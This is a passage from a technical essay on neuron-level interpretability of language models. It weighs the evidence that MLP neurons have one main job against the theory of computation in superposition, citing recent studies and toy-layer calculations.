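SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that is close to zero for very negative numbers and close to its input for large positive ones. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is open, the sign of the second factor determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. Cammarata treats these two cases as separate "poles" of the neuron because they can serve different functions.

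By this count, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic and more weakly on topics including other voyages and the steam engines of the time.

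Many of the offshoots seem to come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning grows by small steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

Other jobs look unrelated only because the analysis ignores the neuron's output. When an automatic tool reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

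### Small circuits made of neurons

Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned the belief that circuits made of neurons must be large (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, for instance "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They estimated how much each neuron affected the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and set all the others to their average activations.

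About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly the whole difference, and replacing those 200 with their averages removed nearly all of it. The model has about 459,000 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Previous comparisons had used a layer's output, where the outgoing weights have already mixed the neurons. Using the activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating effects made them as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

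Arora and colleagues also traced how the model goes from a city to its state to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons handled particular steps, and changing their activations changed the answer. But finding a small circuit for one behavior doesn't show what else its neurons do. In the designed layer with 10,000 neurons, the circuit for "A and B" has only about 25 neurons, and each also helps compute more than a thousand other ANDs.

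### Grouping a neuron's firings by their circuits

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, addresses this question more directly. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, known as experts.

They traced which earlier neurons drove a given firing of a neuron and which later neurons used its output, and they call the result a subcircuit. They then clustered a neuron's subcircuits into modes, which are groups of firings that serve the same kind of computation. N, the three-input neuron, has an activation of 1 on both "A and B" and "A and C", but these firings would have different subcircuits because different inputs drive them and different later neurons use the output.

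Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for an overwhelming share of their causal effect. The rest had only a few important modes. One neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for "tornado". Perhaps this is another case of a neuron's meaning growing by small steps, since both words end in "ado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In another test, setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Neurons had most of their effect on later layers when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

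AI agents wrote a description of each neuron and tested it. Given only the description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions, in the range where the neuron fires strongly, undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

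These last tests mostly measure whether we know a neuron's firing condition. The simulation keeps the neuron's real outgoing weights, so the description doesn't need to include what later layers do with the output. For example, "at least two of A, B and C are present" would predict N's activation perfectly and undo all of the damage, whichever pairs the readers extract. So we learn about roles from the modes rather than from the accuracy of the descriptions.

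### Describing a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, focused on what a neuron contributes to a model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 raises the score of "John" after a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and after one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have nothing else obvious in common, so the neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs. An automatic description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention John.

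This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so whenever the neuron has much effect, it subtracts its output vector. A description based on its positive activations would cover only cases where it has little effect.

To interpret output vectors, Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains, the method changes a layer's state slightly and measures how the final layer changes in response. Averaging this over many texts gives a matrix J for each layer. For a neuron with activation a and output vector w, the estimated change in the score of token t is

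a × (uₜ · Jw),

where uₜ is the vector with which the model reads the score of t from its final layer. VocabProj, the earlier method of describing neurons by the tokens they promote, in effect leaves out J. The J-lens therefore takes account of the layers in between, which are the neuron's readers.

Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

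The "John" neuron suggests how a model could store many more facts than it has neurons without packing unrelated features into the same neurons. One neuron can help with every fact whose answer is "John", while other neurons distinguish those facts from one another. The "John" neuron then contributes to many facts, always in the same way.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both what activates them and what they output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did. Steering is a useful check because it tests the description of a neuron's output, which detection doesn't.

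An average over many texts can still be misleading. If a later layer responds to a neuron in opposite ways in two kinds of context, the effects can cancel in J. A neuron's effect may also depend on how strongly it activates. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer toward one task, but steer toward an unrelated one when added together. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so ordinary neurons may not behave like this, but the vectors show that a fixed output vector doesn't guarantee a fixed effect on later layers.

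Judging one contribution by its highest-scoring token is also risky. In the tiny language model that completed "ACETYLCHOLINE", three paths led to the output: one directly from the current token, one through attention and one through the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson showed in their note for the Transformer Circuits Thread that the paths' highest-scoring tokens were " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION", all of them wrong. The model output the correct "E" because every path gave it a fairly high score.

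### Superposition between layers but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. MLPs are a transformer's layers of neurons. Linsefors expects models to use superposition in the residual stream, the shared set of dimensions that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. This claim is about models close to full capacity, since a model with plenty of spare room wouldn't need superposition anywhere.

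Linsefors gives four reasons, and each connects to results from the theory.

First, superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In the 2025 sequel to *Circuits in Superposition*, which Linsefors co-wrote, interference limits how many circuits fit into a network. It also limits universal AND to about d^(3/2) features when the inputs are also in superposition. But this limit may not apply to gated neurons. When its gate is wide open, a gated neuron roughly multiplies two readings, and Vaintrob and colleagues found that neurons that can compute products could in theory handle far more features than ReLU neurons.

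The second reason is that the residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the 32 layers that share it have 14,336 neurons each, for a total of 112 neurons per dimension.

Third, correcting the errors probably takes more computation than it is worth. For example, in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, a correction layer follows each AND layer, so half of the layers compute nothing new.

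The fourth reason is that when Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small language model into simple parts, the model used fewer parts in its neuron layers than it had neurons. If those layers were computing more features than they have neurons, one might expect more parts than neurons.

This last reason is weaker than it looks, because the number of parts can differ greatly from the number of computed features. The designed layer has 10,000 neurons and computes 499,500 ANDs, but its incoming weights would split into only 1,000 parts, one for each input feature. We might not find the ANDs in the outgoing weights either. When an earlier version of the method split the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, it left the outgoing weights as a single block of rank 50 instead of finding 100 readouts. So a low count fits with Linsefors's view, but a layer that does compute in superposition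 could also give one.

### Replies and contrary evidence

In their August 2026 note, Turner, Wu and Batson still describe neurons as polysemantic. They write that each neuron's activation contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on the context. They used a transcoder for this reason, and generally found the weights between its features easier to interpret than the weights between neurons. But their model had only 1,024 neurons, and a small model may have to share its neurons among features more than a large one does. Cammarata's audits covered much larger models, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

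Image networks also provide a contrary result. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. But Cammarata's results for InceptionV1 suggest that old architectures have unusually messy neurons, so this comparison may be weak evidence about current models.

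*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), one of two published replies to the Goodfire work, points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. The reply allows the same 2.9% rise in loss and measures how many neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, must keep on each token. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), the required share of neurons falls as the models grow, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the required number rises.

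| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even Goodfire's model looks less sparse when measured differently. The experts chosen in each layer have 4,096 neurons between them. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 with the strongest activations, or 7.8%, but they also kept every neuron in an extra expert that processes every token. When that expert's neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together instead, it needs 12%.

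The reply also found that a router can make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons activated most strongly on few distinct tokens. But the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, grouped the same tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

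These counts show how long a full explanation of one prediction would be, but they don't measure how many roles each neuron has. With 286,000 neurons involved, the explanation would be very long even if each neuron had a clear role. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure in a separate study.

The other reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), questions the choice of texts behind the results. An explanation is most valuable if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the reply proposes testing neuron descriptions on random strings of words, patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. This objection is more serious when a neuron has several roles, because a role it has only on unusual text would rarely appear in a sample of ordinary text.

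### Would shared neurons look different?

Those who favor studying neurons directly agree, in practice, that a neuron's role depends on what reads its output. Cammarata rejects the car circuit because nothing reads the combination. Tigges and colleagues define modes partly by how later neurons use the output, and Shone and Dunlap interpret each neuron through its average effect on the rest of the network. They disagree with the theory of computation in superposition about whether neurons share their work heavily. Some of their findings are evidence against heavy sharing, but others are just what it would produce.

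The small effect of removing weak activations is of the second kind. In the designed layer with 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05, only about 2.3% of the neurons are active when five features are present. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero would change nothing, although each neuron helps compute more than a thousand ANDs.

A shared neuron would also rarely serve two features at once. It serves one pair if exactly two of its features are present, and more than one pair if three or more are. When features are sparse, the second case is much less common. For s features chosen at random, three connected features are present about

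[s(s − 1)(s − 2)p³/6] / [s(s − 1)p²/2] = (s − 2)p/3

times as often as two. With s = 5 and p = 0.05, this is 0.05, so only about 5% of the neuron's firings involve more than one pair. The next table also includes the targeted layer, where each neuron connects to 500 of 100,000 features and has 250 assigned pairs.

| Layer | Three features present | Five present | Ten present |
|---|---|---|---|
| universal AND, p = 0.05 | 1.7% | 5% | 13% |
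| targeted, p = 0.005 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

When five features are present, a neuron in the targeted layer would have more than two of its features present on 0.5% of its firings. That is below the 1% that Shone and Dunlap report, even though the neuron has 250 roles. A low rate of "two at once" may therefore mean only that few of a neuron's features occur together.

However, Shone and Dunlap measured what neurons add rather than counting the features present. When A and B activate N, its output also goes to the readers for "A and C" and "B and C". In a network that reads all three pairs, N's output vector is the sum of three directions, so N adds along all three whenever it fires. By this measure, a shared neuron always contributes several things at once.

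The J-lens is more likely to reveal a neuron's unrelated roles when there are few of them. If a neuron serves two features equally, and their directions are perpendicular, the component along each is about 71% as long as the neuron's output vector, so a list of the tokens it promotes should show both. If it serves 1,225 such features equally, each component is only 1/35 as long as the output vector, and the list would probably show nothing recognizable. The finding by Shone and Dunlap is therefore good evidence against neurons with two or three strong, unrelated outputs. To tell whether neurons have a very large number of weak ones, we need to know how much of the output vector the recognizable tokens account for.

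In a given context, most of a shared neuron's contributions may also have no effect. The components that read absent features can have thresholds that remove small errors, and very unlikely tokens stay unlikely when the neuron slightly raises their logits. If we count only the contributions that change the prediction, a shared neuron could again appear to do one thing at a time.

Comparing many firings of the same neuron is more informative. Suppose we sample 100 firings of a neuron in the designed layer. If its 1,225 pairs are equally common, the sample will come from about 96 different pairs, so the neuron has no main job. Pairs in real text wouldn't be equally common, but even if the second most common pair occurred half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, the first would account for only about 13% of firings. So if most neurons in Qwen3-32B have one job that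 dominates their firings, they are not shared in this way.

A milder form of sharing could still escape notice. Imagine a layer of 10,000 neurons in which every neuron has one main job that accounts for 90% of its firings. The other 10% come from 100 rare features, each of which later layers read from 25 neurons. The layer then computes 10,000 common features, plus

10,000 × 100/25 = 40,000

rare ones. It computes five features per neuron, so by the usual definition it computes in superposition. Yet an audit would find that every neuron has one main job. A sample of 100 firings would contain about ten odd cases, nearly all different, which could easily pass for noise.

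Such a neuron would also do well in the other tests. In a detection test where half the passages activate the neuron and half are random, a description of its main job would correctly classify about 90% of the first half and nearly all of the second, or about 95% overall. Removing the rare activity would barely change the average loss, because each of the features behind it seldom occurs. This layer is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that language models are built like it, but the evidence for one main job per neuron doesn't rule it out.

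### Counting roles per neuron and neurons per role

To tell the two pictures apart, we could count two things. Let k be the average number of features that a neuron serves, and n the average number of neurons that serve a feature. Counting the connections between neurons and features from either side must give the same total, so kd = nm′. The number of computed features per neuron is therefore

m′/d = k/n.

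A layer computes in superposition when its neurons have more roles, on average, than its features have neurons.

| Layer | Roles per neuron, k | Neurons per feature, n | Features per neuron, m′/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| one neuron for each AND | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| universal AND, 10,000 neurons | about 1,250 | 25 | 50 |
| targeted layer, 10,000 neurons | 250 | 25 | 10 |
| trained on the fourth power | 10 to 12 | 5 to 7 | 2 |
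| trained on universal AND | 4,950 | nearly 1,000 | about 5 |

Neither k nor n alone shows whether a layer computes in superposition. A polysemantic neuron has a k above 1, but if each of its features also uses many neurons, the layer may compute no more features than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons contribute to one piece of knowledge, but this is not a sign of computation in superposition either. Using more neurons per feature increases n, so a layer would need an even larger k to compute more features than neurons.

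The modes that Tigges and colleagues found are the closest thing to a measurement of k in a large model. If k is 1 or 2 and most features depend on several neurons, the layers don't compute in superposition. But both conditions would have to hold for rare and weak activity too, since the 100 rare roles per neuron determined whether the hypothetical layer computed in superposition.

A better measurement would start with a random sample of a neuron's firings, including weak ones, on varied text. It would identify which later computations the neuron contributes to each time it fires, and group the firings by those computations rather than by how similar the texts seem. It would then count how many neurons supply each feature, using the same threshold for what counts as a contribution. It would also have to switch off neurons in groups rather than one at a time.

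Researchers would also need to check the method on networks whose neurons' roles are already known. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that common interpretability methods, including some that test causes, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It recommends comparing each explanation with explicit alternatives. Researchers could apply the method to the network trained on the fourth power of the error, where each neuron has 10 to 12 roles. If the method reported one main role for most of those neurons, the same result in a language model would not be evidence against sharing.
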